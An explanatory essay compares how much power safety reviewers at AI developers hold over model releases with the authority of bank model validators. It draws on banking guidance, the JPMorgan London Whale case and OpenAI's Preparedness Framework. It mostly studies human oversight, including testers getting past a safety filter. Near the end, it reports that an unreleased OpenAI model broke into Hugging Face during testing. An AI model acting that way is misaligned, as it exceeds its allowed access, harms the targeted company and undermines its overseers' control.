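# Binding veto or advisory recommendation: the powers of safety reviewers at AI developers, compared with bank model validators

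## What a reviewer's power consists of

Banks and developers of advanced AI both employ people to check a model before the organization relies on it or releases it. Bank model validators, who are independent of the model's developers and users, test whether it is sound for its intended use. Safety reviewers at AI developers assess a model's risks and safeguards. The jobs are similar, but banks have long given validators authority to restrict or reject a model, while safety reviewers at AI developers mostly make recommendations, and executives or directors decide.

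### Models, validators and safety reviews

The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. The OCC supervises national banks in the United States. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold. Problems arise either because a model contains an error or because someone uses a sound model for a purpose it does not suit.

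A bank's model validator checks the model's design, including the data and assumptions behind it, monitors the model once it is in use, and compares its forecasts with what happened. Bankers call one form of that comparison back-testing. For example, if a model forecasts the worst loss a trading desk should expect on all but a few days, the validator can count the days on which the desk lost more. Validators should generally have no part in building the model and no stake in whether it passes.

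Reviewers at a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, assess systems that write text and code and can act on computers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers that had published a safety framework, a policy for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment.

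In the process outlined in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first test whether the model crosses a threshold, for example whether it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. If it does, they list the ways the harm could come about, match safeguards to each, measure how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining ("residual") risk. The reviewers can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has, as a precaution, treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it.

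A bank model validator can often compare a model's forecasts with later outcomes, but a safety reviewer has no series of past catastrophes to test a forecast against and must rely on indirect tests and judgment. An executive who wants to release a model will usually find something to dispute in the reviewer's finding, so it matters a good deal whose view prevails.

The dispute is over the release decision, meaning the decision to deploy a model, delay it, restrict it or withhold it. Release here includes deployment within the company. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large frontier developers to publish how they review risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally." Under the section, each developer settles who makes that decision. Outsiders know less about decisions on internal use. *Open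 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that governance mechanisms for internal deployment may be largely absent.

### Effective challenge, in two versions

Bank supervisors call review that works "effective challenge." In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC defined it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes." Producing changes is the more demanding requirement, and even a brilliant critique does not meet the definition if it changes nothing.

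Under the 2011 text, effective challenge depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are stronger when they are separate from the model's development and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Competence means technical knowledge and modeling skill. Challengers also need enough influence to ensure that someone acts on the problems they find, which depends on "explicit authority," their standing in the bank and the backing of senior managers. According to the supervisors, evidence of influence would be a pattern of actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation.

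The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced that text. It defines effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective experts who evaluate model risk and effect appropriate changes" throughout a model's life. These experts need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change." The new definition replaces competence with expertise and incentives with independence. It keeps influence, and "any change" is if anything a more demanding standard than before. But it no longer lists the sources of that influence, and so omits the phrase "explicit authority."

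The new guidance is also less binding. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from its scope. So effective challenge, as the agencies define it, does not govern a bank's own chatbot or the company that built it, and it can be applied to AI developers only by analogy.

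Neither definition mentions a veto. Both require influence, and an organization can grant influence in quite different amounts.

### Seven degrees of power

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They insist that recommending a stop or requesting a delay does not count as stopping the system. Several arrangements fall between checking and stopping, and a hypothetical case helps to tell them apart.

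Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday. The model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so engineers have added a filter to block requests for such help. In the last week of testing, the reviewer's team gets past the filter in 9 of 60 attempts, and the reviewer judges it inadequate. The head of product wants to keep the date. The chief executive normally decides on releases and reports to a board of directors. What happens next depends on which of the following powers, listed from weakest to strongest, the reviewer holds.

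1. With a right to information, the reviewer can demand the test logs, question the engineers and so learn that the filter fails. The right stops there. The chief executive has no duty to hear the finding, and the model can go out on Monday.

2. With a right to give advice, the reviewer takes the finding to the chief executive and recommends, say, a release to vetted laboratories only. The chief executive may agree, agree in part, or release to everyone without giving a reason. Some rules at least make the chief executive wait for the advice; others, OpenAI's among them, let leadership decide without the reviewers.

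3. Where advice must be answered in writing, the chief executive can still release on Monday but must first put on record why 9 failures in 60 are tolerable. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record of this kind, which shows whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored a challenge and names whoever overrode it. They also describe how it goes wrong: if staff log the challenge after the decision, the record proves that someone heard the dissent, not that the dissent could have altered anything.

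4. With a delaying veto, the reviewer stops Monday's release and states what would lift the hold, perhaps no more than 1 failure in a fresh set of 60 attempts. The next move belongs to the engineers, who repair the filter and run the tests again. Once the filter passes, the reviewer has to let the model go.

5. Under joint approval, the release needs the signatures of both the chief executive and the reviewer. The reviewer declines to sign, and need not name a condition that would change the answer. The chief executive cannot proceed alone but can bargain, and the two may settle on the vetted laboratories. If they settle on nothing, the model stays unreleased.

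6. With a veto that only a higher body can override, the reviewer forbids the release and the chief executive's one remaining route is to persuade the board. The directors hear both sides and either uphold the veto or set it aside.

7. With a final veto, there is no appeal. The company can repair the filter and submit the model again, or it can drop the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, whoever has the better argument.

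A reviewer's power to stop a release is a binding veto if the people who want the release cannot override it on their own. Joint approval and the two strongest vetoes meet this definition. The delaying veto is harder to classify because much depends on who certifies the repair. If the head of product can declare the filter fixed, the hold may end quickly. If only the reviewer can, a strict enough condition will in effect prohibit the release.

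Few reviewers have binding powers. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines how a company might set up a body to oversee its conduct, including its model releases. It concludes that a body inside the company can hardly make legally binding decisions. An outside body can do so by contract, but it cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach. The only ethics board it found with binding powers is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, not on releases of AI models.

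A reviewer can also have more influence than its formal rank on this scale suggests. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board without binding powers can publish its view or threaten to resign, and that employees can threaten to leave. In the invented case, a chief executive who is free to ignore the reviewer may still hold the release if half the safety team would quit over it. But this influence depends on the people and circumstances, and a company cannot write it into a policy.

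### Three questions inside the word "veto"

A reviewer's power depends on who decides first, who can reverse that decision, and who appoints and can remove the reviewer. The word "veto" doesn't distinguish between these, so two companies can both say their reviewer has a veto and mean different things. Different groups can also hold these powers. At OpenAI, for example, leadership decides on releases and appoints the reviewers, while the board can reverse release decisions.

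The first decision stands unless someone else steps in, so a reviewer's power depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Suppose a model is due for release on Monday, and the reviewer falls ill on Friday and files no finding. If the reviewer only advises, or has a veto but must actively use it, the model is released. If the rules require the reviewer's consent, the release has to wait. When testing time is short, as it often is at AI developers, a right to object can therefore give a reviewer much less power than a right to withhold approval, even if both count as vetoes on paper.

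The power to reverse a release decision can take two forms, and policies do not always specify which one they mean. A board may be able to stop a release that the chief executive has approved, permit one that the reviewer has blocked, or both. The first power adds another check on releases. The second is an override, a decision by someone with higher authority to proceed against a reviewer's finding. The conditions for an override can be strict or loose. Schuett and colleagues suggest one possible rule, under which directors could overrule an ethics board only with the same voting majority that the ethics board itself had reached. Timing limits the power to stop a release. A company that serves a model from its own computers can switch it off after release, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numerical values that make the model work. For such decisions,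 as Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, control exists only if someone can exercise it beforehand.

A reviewer's power also depends on who can appoint and remove the reviewer, even though this plays no visible part in any single release. A chief executive who faces a final veto but can replace the reviewer at will can have a new reviewer within days. Even without being replaced, a reviewer who expects to need reappointment may object less often. Schuett and colleagues note that senior management or the directors can disband an internal board at any time. For boards meant to be independent, they recommend that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that a member's substantive decisions never count as such a reason. They also expect a board that chooses its own later members to stay more independent than one whose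 members the company selects. Bank supervisors addressed the same problem through pay and rank. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that banks tie validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they were. They also said that the person to whom validators report should have enough stature to get the problems validators find fixed.

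## How a bank's validators can block a model

A bank's validators can block a model because the bank's own policy bars staff from relying on it until someone with the right authority approves it. The validators therefore rarely have to forbid anything. In some banks they give the approval themselves, while in others they send a recommendation to a committee or a senior manager, who acts on their findings. Supervisors in the United States, Britain and Canada have each described how the process should work, and they differ on how much power validators should have to block a model.

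### From submission to decision

Suppose a bank's mortgage department wants to use a new model that estimates how likely each applicant is to default. The model, built by a team of statisticians, would let loan officers approve many applications without waiting for a specialist. The validators work in the bank's risk department and report to a different manager.

The statisticians first submit the model with documentation of its purpose, data, theory, tests and known weaknesses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for enough detail that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates. Under the Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), an independent expert should also be able to reproduce the model's results from the documents. The bank enters the model in an inventory and rates how much damage an error in it could do. The rating determines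 how deep the review goes. It also determines how senior the approver must be under *Guideline E-23* (2025), which Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply to banks and insurers from May 2027.

The validators then look for places where the model is wrong. They examine its theory and data, change the inputs slightly to see whether the estimates jump, and compare its results with those of a rival model. Their best evidence comes from loans with known outcomes that the statisticians did not use to build the model. Suppose there are 10,000 of these loans. The model forecasts 120 defaults among the 8,000 borrowers with salaries, close to the actual 124, but only 40 among the 2,000 who are self-employed, of whom 100 defaulted. The validators report this, along with what they examined and whether the bank should adjust the model or add other safeguards.

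Validators also grade their findings. Supervisors prescribe no scale, but banks commonly use high, medium and low, and set a deadline for fixing each finding. In this example, the forecasting error for self-employed borrowers would be a high finding, and a poorly documented data source might be a low one. Under the bank's policy, the mortgage department can usually start using a model while its statisticians deal with a low finding, but a high one can hold the model back. If the statisticians persuade the validators to grade the forecasting error as medium, the department may get to use the model without anyone overruling the validators.

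The approver then decides whether to approve, restrict or reject the model. The approver might allow it for salaried borrowers only, and have specialists continue to assess the self-employed. If the statisticians can find more data on self-employed borrowers, they can rebuild that part of the model and submit it again. If the design cannot capture irregular incomes, the approver rejects the model for those borrowers. The bank records the decision and any restrictions in its inventory, so that a loan officer or auditor can check what the model may be used for. In Britain, the approver is also expected to ensure that the bank makes the repairs the validators recommended.

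The mortgage department may object that self-employed borrowers are the customers it most wants. It can take the dispute to a model risk committee, a group of senior staff that rules on models, or to the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk. The committee or officer reviews the validators' report, the statisticians' reply and the department's business case, then makes a decision and sets any conditions. Validators can also escalate. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted them to have explicit authority to take their findings higher, and the Bank of England expects them to have access to the board or its committees.

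Finally, the committee may override the finding. It could let the department use the model for self-employed borrowers for six months if the department multiplies each forecast by 2.5, raising the expected default rate from 2% to the 5% that occurred. Under the Canadian guideline, a bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has safeguards like this multiplier in place, or if the "model stakeholder group" justifies using the model anyway. OSFI defines stakeholders to include the model's owner, developers and users, so the people who want the model can help write the justification, although somebody else has to accept it. British supervisors are stricter about a model that lacks approval or validation. They expect its use to be temporary and supported by senior management.

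The 2011 American guidance called for banks to review every model at least once a year and validate it again after any material change, so approval is not permanent. If defaults among salaried borrowers later rise far above the model's forecasts, the validators can review the model again, and the bank can return to its old method the next day.

### What American supervisors asked for in 2011

American bankers call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. For fifteen years it was the standard American statement of the powers validators and their colleagues should have. It stated, "Control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models." The same staff were to monitor any limits on use and could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, subject to other controls.

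The guidance also said that if validation turned up significant deficiencies, the bank should not allow the model's use, or should permit it "only under very tight constraints until those issues are resolved." If the deficiencies were too severe to address within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model. The first rule resembles a delaying veto. Rejection goes further, because the developers must find a different approach.

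The guidance did not specify exactly who held these powers. "Control staff" managed risk limits and made sure that independent validation took place, and a bank could give the job to individuals, committees or both. The Federal Reserve and OCC described validators separately, as staff with "explicit authority to challenge developers and users" and to elevate their findings. A bank could follow the guidance with validators who had no right to restrict anything, as long as the risk managers they reported to had that right. The guidance also said that a hopeless model should be rejected, but not who should reject it.

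Each bank therefore had to decide in its own policy whether validators could block a model. The guidance called for policies that set out roles, authority and reporting lines, and for the board or its delegates to approve them and review them every year. This policy gives validators the authority to refuse a model. If the head of mortgages uses a restricted model anyway, he violates bank policy. Internal auditors, who were supposed to check how the bank set and monitored limits on models, may find the breach and report it to the board.

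Bank examiners put outside pressure on banks. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a covering letter to the head of supervision at each regional Reserve Bank, offered the accompanying guidance to both banks and supervisors for assessing how a bank managed its models. A bank could organize itself differently without breaking the law, because the guidance was not a regulation. But an examiner could read the same validation reports as the auditors, ask why the bank had kept using a model with an unresolved high-severity finding, and criticize the bank if the answer was poor. The risk of such criticism gave executives a practical reason to let validators win some arguments.

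Those executives still outranked the validators. In the covering letter, the Federal Reserve made senior management responsible for ensuring that the bank responded properly to a model's limitations, for example by restricting the model's use. Senior managers also reviewed the validation findings and had to ensure that effective challenge took place. Board members were to keep the bank's overall model risk within their tolerance and direct changes where needed.

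Whether such a validator has a binding veto depends on who wants the model. The head of mortgages cannot set aside a restriction alone, so the veto binds him. The chief executive can change the policy, replace the chief risk officer or back an appeal, so a validator who opposes the chief executive can do little more than recommend strongly, though an examiner may ask questions later. Most bank models matter a great deal to one department and hardly at all to the chief executive, so this limit weakens validators less than it seems to. A safety reviewer at an AI developer, however, usually assesses the company's main product, which the chief executive is likely to care about.

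### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, has no equivalent of the earlier sentence on authority to restrict models. It also omits the instructions to withhold a model with significant deficiencies and to reject one that is beyond repair. Instead, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that validation clarifies "whether corrective actions may be warranted." If a model performs much worse than expected, banks "generally consider" whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. The new guidance assigns no duties to boards or senior management and no longer calls for reviews at least once a year.

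Limits on use remain, but as a possible control on models used before validation. The agencies say validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use," although an urgent business need may require a bank to start earlier. They suggest that the bank then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and add controls, such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The 2011 guidance also allowed use before full validation, but because of missing data and similar obstacles rather than an urgent business need, which a department can nearly always claim.

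The agencies further state that the quality of validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure." This is a fair point, since a separate validation department gives no protection if it approves every model, and a small bank may get a tougher review from two good statisticians in neighboring teams. Supervisors had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and that they would judge it by actions and outcomes. But those outcomes included what management did about the problems that reviewers raised. Rigor does not cover that response, because managers can ignore even a rigorous review.

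The omission may matter less than it appears to, because effective challenge still requires reviewers with enough standing and influence to bring about change. One bank could reasonably conclude that its validators need a right to restrict models to have that influence. Another could conclude that a respected head of validation with a seat on the relevant committee is enough. Under the old text, the second bank would have had to explain why its validators lacked that right.

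Examiners now have little basis for asking a bank to explain a departure from the guidance, because the departure is not in itself grounds for criticism. In a footnote, the agencies cite their 2021 rules on the status of guidance. Under those rules, examiners were already not supposed to criticize banks on that ground, so SR 11-7 had lost some of its force well before its repeal. To act now, examiners have to show that the bank's conduct is unlawful or dangerous, whereas earlier they could start from the fact that validators lacked a power the guidance recommended.

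None of this takes the power away from any validator. If a bank wrote a right to restrict models into its policy after 2011, that right remains in force until the bank amends the policy. The bank may see good reasons to keep the right, since its executives also lose money when models fail.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic systems, and the Federal Reserve and its partners leave the choice of controls for those systems to each bank's risk management. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as a neural network that scores loan applications.

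### Recommendations in Britain and Canada, permission in Europe

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, still lists the authority to restrict models among the things that make a bank's model controls effective, a point American supervisors have dropped. Its principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks should have separate reporting lines for validators and developers, the kind of structural requirement that American supervisors play down in SR 26-2. They must also put a named senior manager in charge of model risk.

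British validators give their opinion and recommendation to the bank's "model approval authority," a committee or individual that makes the formal decision. When validators find a significant deficiency, the Bank of England only expects the bank to "consider" restrictions, such as strict controls or a ban on using the model for particular purposes. The American text of 2011 was firmer, offering only two choices, tight constraints or no use at all.

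Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, defines model reviewers and model approvers as separate roles. The reviewer assesses the model and reports findings with "an overall recommendation on approval." The approver, often a model risk committee or a senior manager, has the authority to approve it. The approver judges whether the model suits its intended use and confirms both its risk rating and the assessment of residual risk. Generative AI is also covered, because OSFI's definition of a model includes AI methods and the OECD definition of AI it uses includes systems that generate content.

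On the scale of reviewers' powers, British and Canadian validators are closer to advisers than the usual description of banking suggests. Their advice is still hard to ignore, for two reasons. The bank must approve a model before relying on it, so the department that wants the model can't use it if the decision is delayed or never comes. And the approver usually has responsibilities beyond that department's profits. If a bank let the head of mortgages approve the mortgage model, the validators' recommendation would be much easier to ignore, even if they wrote the same report.

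Public authorities can veto some of the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Banks must fund part of their business with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that measures its risks with its own model can hold less capital if the model gives low estimates. The entire bank, including its chief executive, therefore gains from a lenient model, and an internal validator is poorly placed to resist. For this reason, the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013 requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission to use an internal credit-risk model to calculate capital, and again to make a material change to the model. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. British banks need similar permission, and American rules also require approval for some capital models.

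No one inside the bank can override a supervisor's refusal. The bank can improve the model and apply again, and in the meantime it calculates its capital with the rules' standard formulas. Supervisors can refuse a model in large part because this fallback lets the bank keep doing business, though the business becomes more expensive.

### How a flawed model got through at JPMorgan

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, was over its risk limit. Its traders in London had built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so big that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. JPMorgan's own management task force investigated and published its report in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations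 published the findings of its own investigation, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March.

The limit applied to value-at-risk, which at JPMorgan meant a loss that the portfolio should exceed on no more than 5 days in 100. In mid-January the office exceeded its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over its own $125 million limit for four days in a row. According to the Senate report, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million.

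A new model was already in development. The task force found that a trader had told the modeler to develop it, and that the modeler reported to this trader at the time. Both thought the existing model overstated the risk, as did the office's market risk staff. The modeler had never built a value-at-risk model before and did not get the help he asked for.

Before the office could switch models, it needed approval from the bank's Model Review Group, whose job was independent validation. The group knew why the office wanted approval quickly. During the breach, executives were told by email that approval was close and that the new model would cut the office's measured risk by nearly half. The task force found some evidence that the group sped up its review under this pressure and became more willing to overlook practical flaws. The group asked for only limited back-testing and did not analyze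 the results well enough.

The reviewers knew about one of those flaws. Staff ran the model by copying data by hand between a series of spreadsheets, a process the reviewers described as error-prone. They approved the model on January 30 anyway, under a plan for the office to automate the calculation, though they had no good grounds for believing it could do so in time. Nobody went back to check, and the office never automated the calculation.

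According to the Senate report, the office's value-at-risk for January 27 was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. The change immediately brought the office well within its limit again, although it hadn't sold anything.

After the losses became public, the bank found that the spreadsheets contained a mistake in arithmetic. The modeler had meant to express each change in a rate relative to the average of the old and new values. The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead. Write *a* for the old rate and *b* for the new one:

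- intended: (*b* − *a*) ÷ ((*a* + *b*) ÷ 2)
- in the spreadsheet: (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The spreadsheet's result is always half that of the intended formula. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives a change of about 9.5%, and the spreadsheet gave about 4.8%. This made markets look calmer than they were, and the task force concluded that the error probably halved the volatility in the calculation and lowered the value-at-risk. The error may not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million, because the new model also used a different method.

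In the first three months of 2012 the traders tripled the portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion by the Senate's count. On May 10 the bank announced losses of about $2 billion, withdrew the new model and returned to the old one. It also corrected the office's published average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By the end of the year the losses had reached at least $6.2 billion.

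The Model Review Group could have withheld its approval until the spreadsheets were gone. Under SR 11-7, which had been in force for nine months, a model with a significant deficiency should have stayed out of use or operated under tight constraints until the office had fixed the deficiency. The group instead approved the model on the office's promise to fix the problem later, which left the office little reason to hurry. Such a condition is much weaker than a delaying veto, though the two can look almost the same in an approval memo.

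The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC had also warned that users are less likely to challenge a model's output when it gives them an advantage. That bias was at work in London, where the model's users had complained that the old figure was too high. When the new figure came out at half the size, nobody there had an interest in asking why. The task force also found that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices.

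It is harder to say how much of the loss a refusal would have prevented. Value-at-risk was one of several limits on the office, and the Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of its risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. They criticized the OCC, the bank's main supervisor, for failing to look into the breaches. Managers tolerated most of them and might have tolerated another. But the temporary increase in the value-at-risk limit was due to expire at the end of January, a day after the Model Review Group approved the new model. If the old model had stayed in place, a senior executive would have had to raise the limit again or tell the traders to cut their positions.

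## Safety groups that advise while company leadership decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from several departments, who review the evidence on a model's most severe risks and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. A release does not require the group's approval, whereas JPMorgan's traders needed the Model Review Group's approval before they could switch to their new model.

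### How a release passes through the group

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds in each area. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at either threshold need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

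Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that may be High in biology. Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The results go to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. In deciding, it considers how reliable the tests were as well as the scores.

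If the group finds that the model is High, the group also needs a Safeguards Report covering the safeguards, the residual risk and any gaps in the information. Suppose the main safeguard is the filter from the earlier example, which testers got past in 9 of 60 attempts. The group can recommend deployment if it is confident in the filter. It can also ask for more evidence, such as a test with 600 attempts instead of 60, or find the filter insufficient and propose a better one or a narrower release.

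The group cannot forbid the release. It is supposed to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. It then sends its recommendation and reasons to the chief executive, who can accept or reject them.

The group decides some things itself. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision, and a model outside the framework needs neither report. If a product team wants to let customers retrain an existing model on their own data and calls this a minor feature, the group can rule that it is a significant change and that the old Safeguards Report no longer applies. The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and can ask for a deep dive whenever early tests suggest that a model is close to Critical.

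The group's power to classify models is less secure. Under the framework, the group "determines" whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a finding of High triggers the requirement for safeguards, much as a validator's high-severity finding does at a bank. But the framework also gives leadership "all final decisions" and does not specify whether leadership can reverse a classification, so a chief executive who disputed one could argue that the decision was theirs to make.

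### What Appendix B gives to leadership

Under Appendix B of the framework, leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person he designates, decides whether to deploy and accepts any residual risk. It appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

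The appendix also lets leadership decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot hold up a decision by being slow. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster," a term from the US Senate, where a minority can block a bill by refusing to let debate end. If the group has asked for 600 more attempts on the filter and the testers need three weeks, the chief executive can release the model in the meantime. A bank department usually has to wait for its validators to finish, even when they are three weeks late.

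The appointment rules weaken the group further. Because the chair can settle disagreements among the members, a chief executive who wants different advice may need to replace only one person, and can do so by letting a one-year term expire. OpenAI's stated reasons for short terms are reasonable, since it wants both fresh perspectives and some continuity. But a bank's head of validation has no fixed term, and so can oppose a model without worrying about reappointment.

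The group also depends on the staff who test models and write its reports, and their place in the company changed in 2026. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over as head of safety. If one person is responsible for both advancing research and finding its dangers, that person may settle disagreements between research and safety before they reach the advisory group. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

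That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the advisory group, the board committee and another council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right about the fear, the advisory group will hear less about a model's weaknesses, whatever its formal powers.

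### A rule that binds, and who judges whether it is met

OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 that it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The company wrote this document to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

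The rule against deploying a model whose risk is too high limits what leadership may do, but leadership judges whether a model complies. The rule is therefore compatible with Appendix B, under which leadership, including the chief executive, can accept any residual risk. The newer framework refers readers back to Appendix B for the details of who decides on deployment.

The requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk sets no numerical threshold, so the advisory group and the chief executive could read the same reports and disagree. If each attempt to get past the filter has an independent 9 in 60 (15%) chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of getting through at least once. If OpenAI banned accounts after three suspicious requests, the chance would fall to about 39% (1 − 0.85³). The advisory group might find this far too high,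 especially as a banned attacker can open another account. The chief executive might reply that hardly anyone who gets an answer could turn it into a weapon.

OpenAI's chief executive would break the rule only if he conceded that the risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway. If he says he finds the risk acceptable, he has followed the rule. The rule therefore discourages him from openly overriding the safety group, but allows the same release if he disagrees with the group's finding. Banks are more candid about overrides. A bank committee that lets a department use a flawed model for six months, as in the mortgage example, acknowledges that it is making an exception and limits it. A chief executive who rejects the safety group's finding has no reason to call the release an exception, and therefore no reason to set similar limits on it.

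The rule still has some force, because California can fine a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own published framework, and a chief executive would have trouble defending a release if the reports contained no evidence that the safeguards worked. OpenAI also has to document why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that might change. The group's recommendations "inform" this justification, along with those of outside experts where available and appropriate. But leadership does not have to respond to the group's objections, so the requirement is weaker than a duty to answer advice in writing.

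The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance. A required level would help the advisory group in particular. If the framework said, for instance, that testers must fail in at least 59 of 60 attempts, the group could show that the safeguards had missed the standard, and the chief executive would have to change the standard or visibly break it.

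Leadership can also change the Preparedness Framework itself. The advisory group reviews proposed changes, but leadership can reject its recommendations. One provision allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The provision does not give the advisory group a veto over the change.

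### The update expected before the first Critical model

In April 2025 OpenAI had no models at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not yet specified what safeguards such a model would need, and under the framework it should "halt further development" until it had done so.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, but let other work continue. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company "will evolve" the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)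 confirmed that the model was Critical, the first to get that designation, and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

No revised framework appears to have come out before then or in the weeks after. The September 1 announcement uses the 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still sorts its tests by the old categories and thresholds. The advisory group had no published standard for Critical models against which to judge the safeguards. The company was designing those safeguards, deciding what would count as enough and preparing the release in the same few weeks. Its announcements did describe the safeguards in some detail, including isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra does with tools. OpenAI could say that these descriptions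 specified the missing safeguards and that "expect" was never a promise.

OpenAI's four announcements about Astra between August 7 and September 3 do not mention the Safety Advisory Group. They attribute the conclusions to "we", so an outsider cannot tell from them whether the group recommended the release, objected to part of it or took part at all.

The framework's focus on deployment also left a gap. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The framework covers models under development only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest they could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company was not monitoring this model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after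 the Hugging Face breach*). A group that mainly reviews planned deployments has little chance to object to an unforeseen danger that arises earlier.

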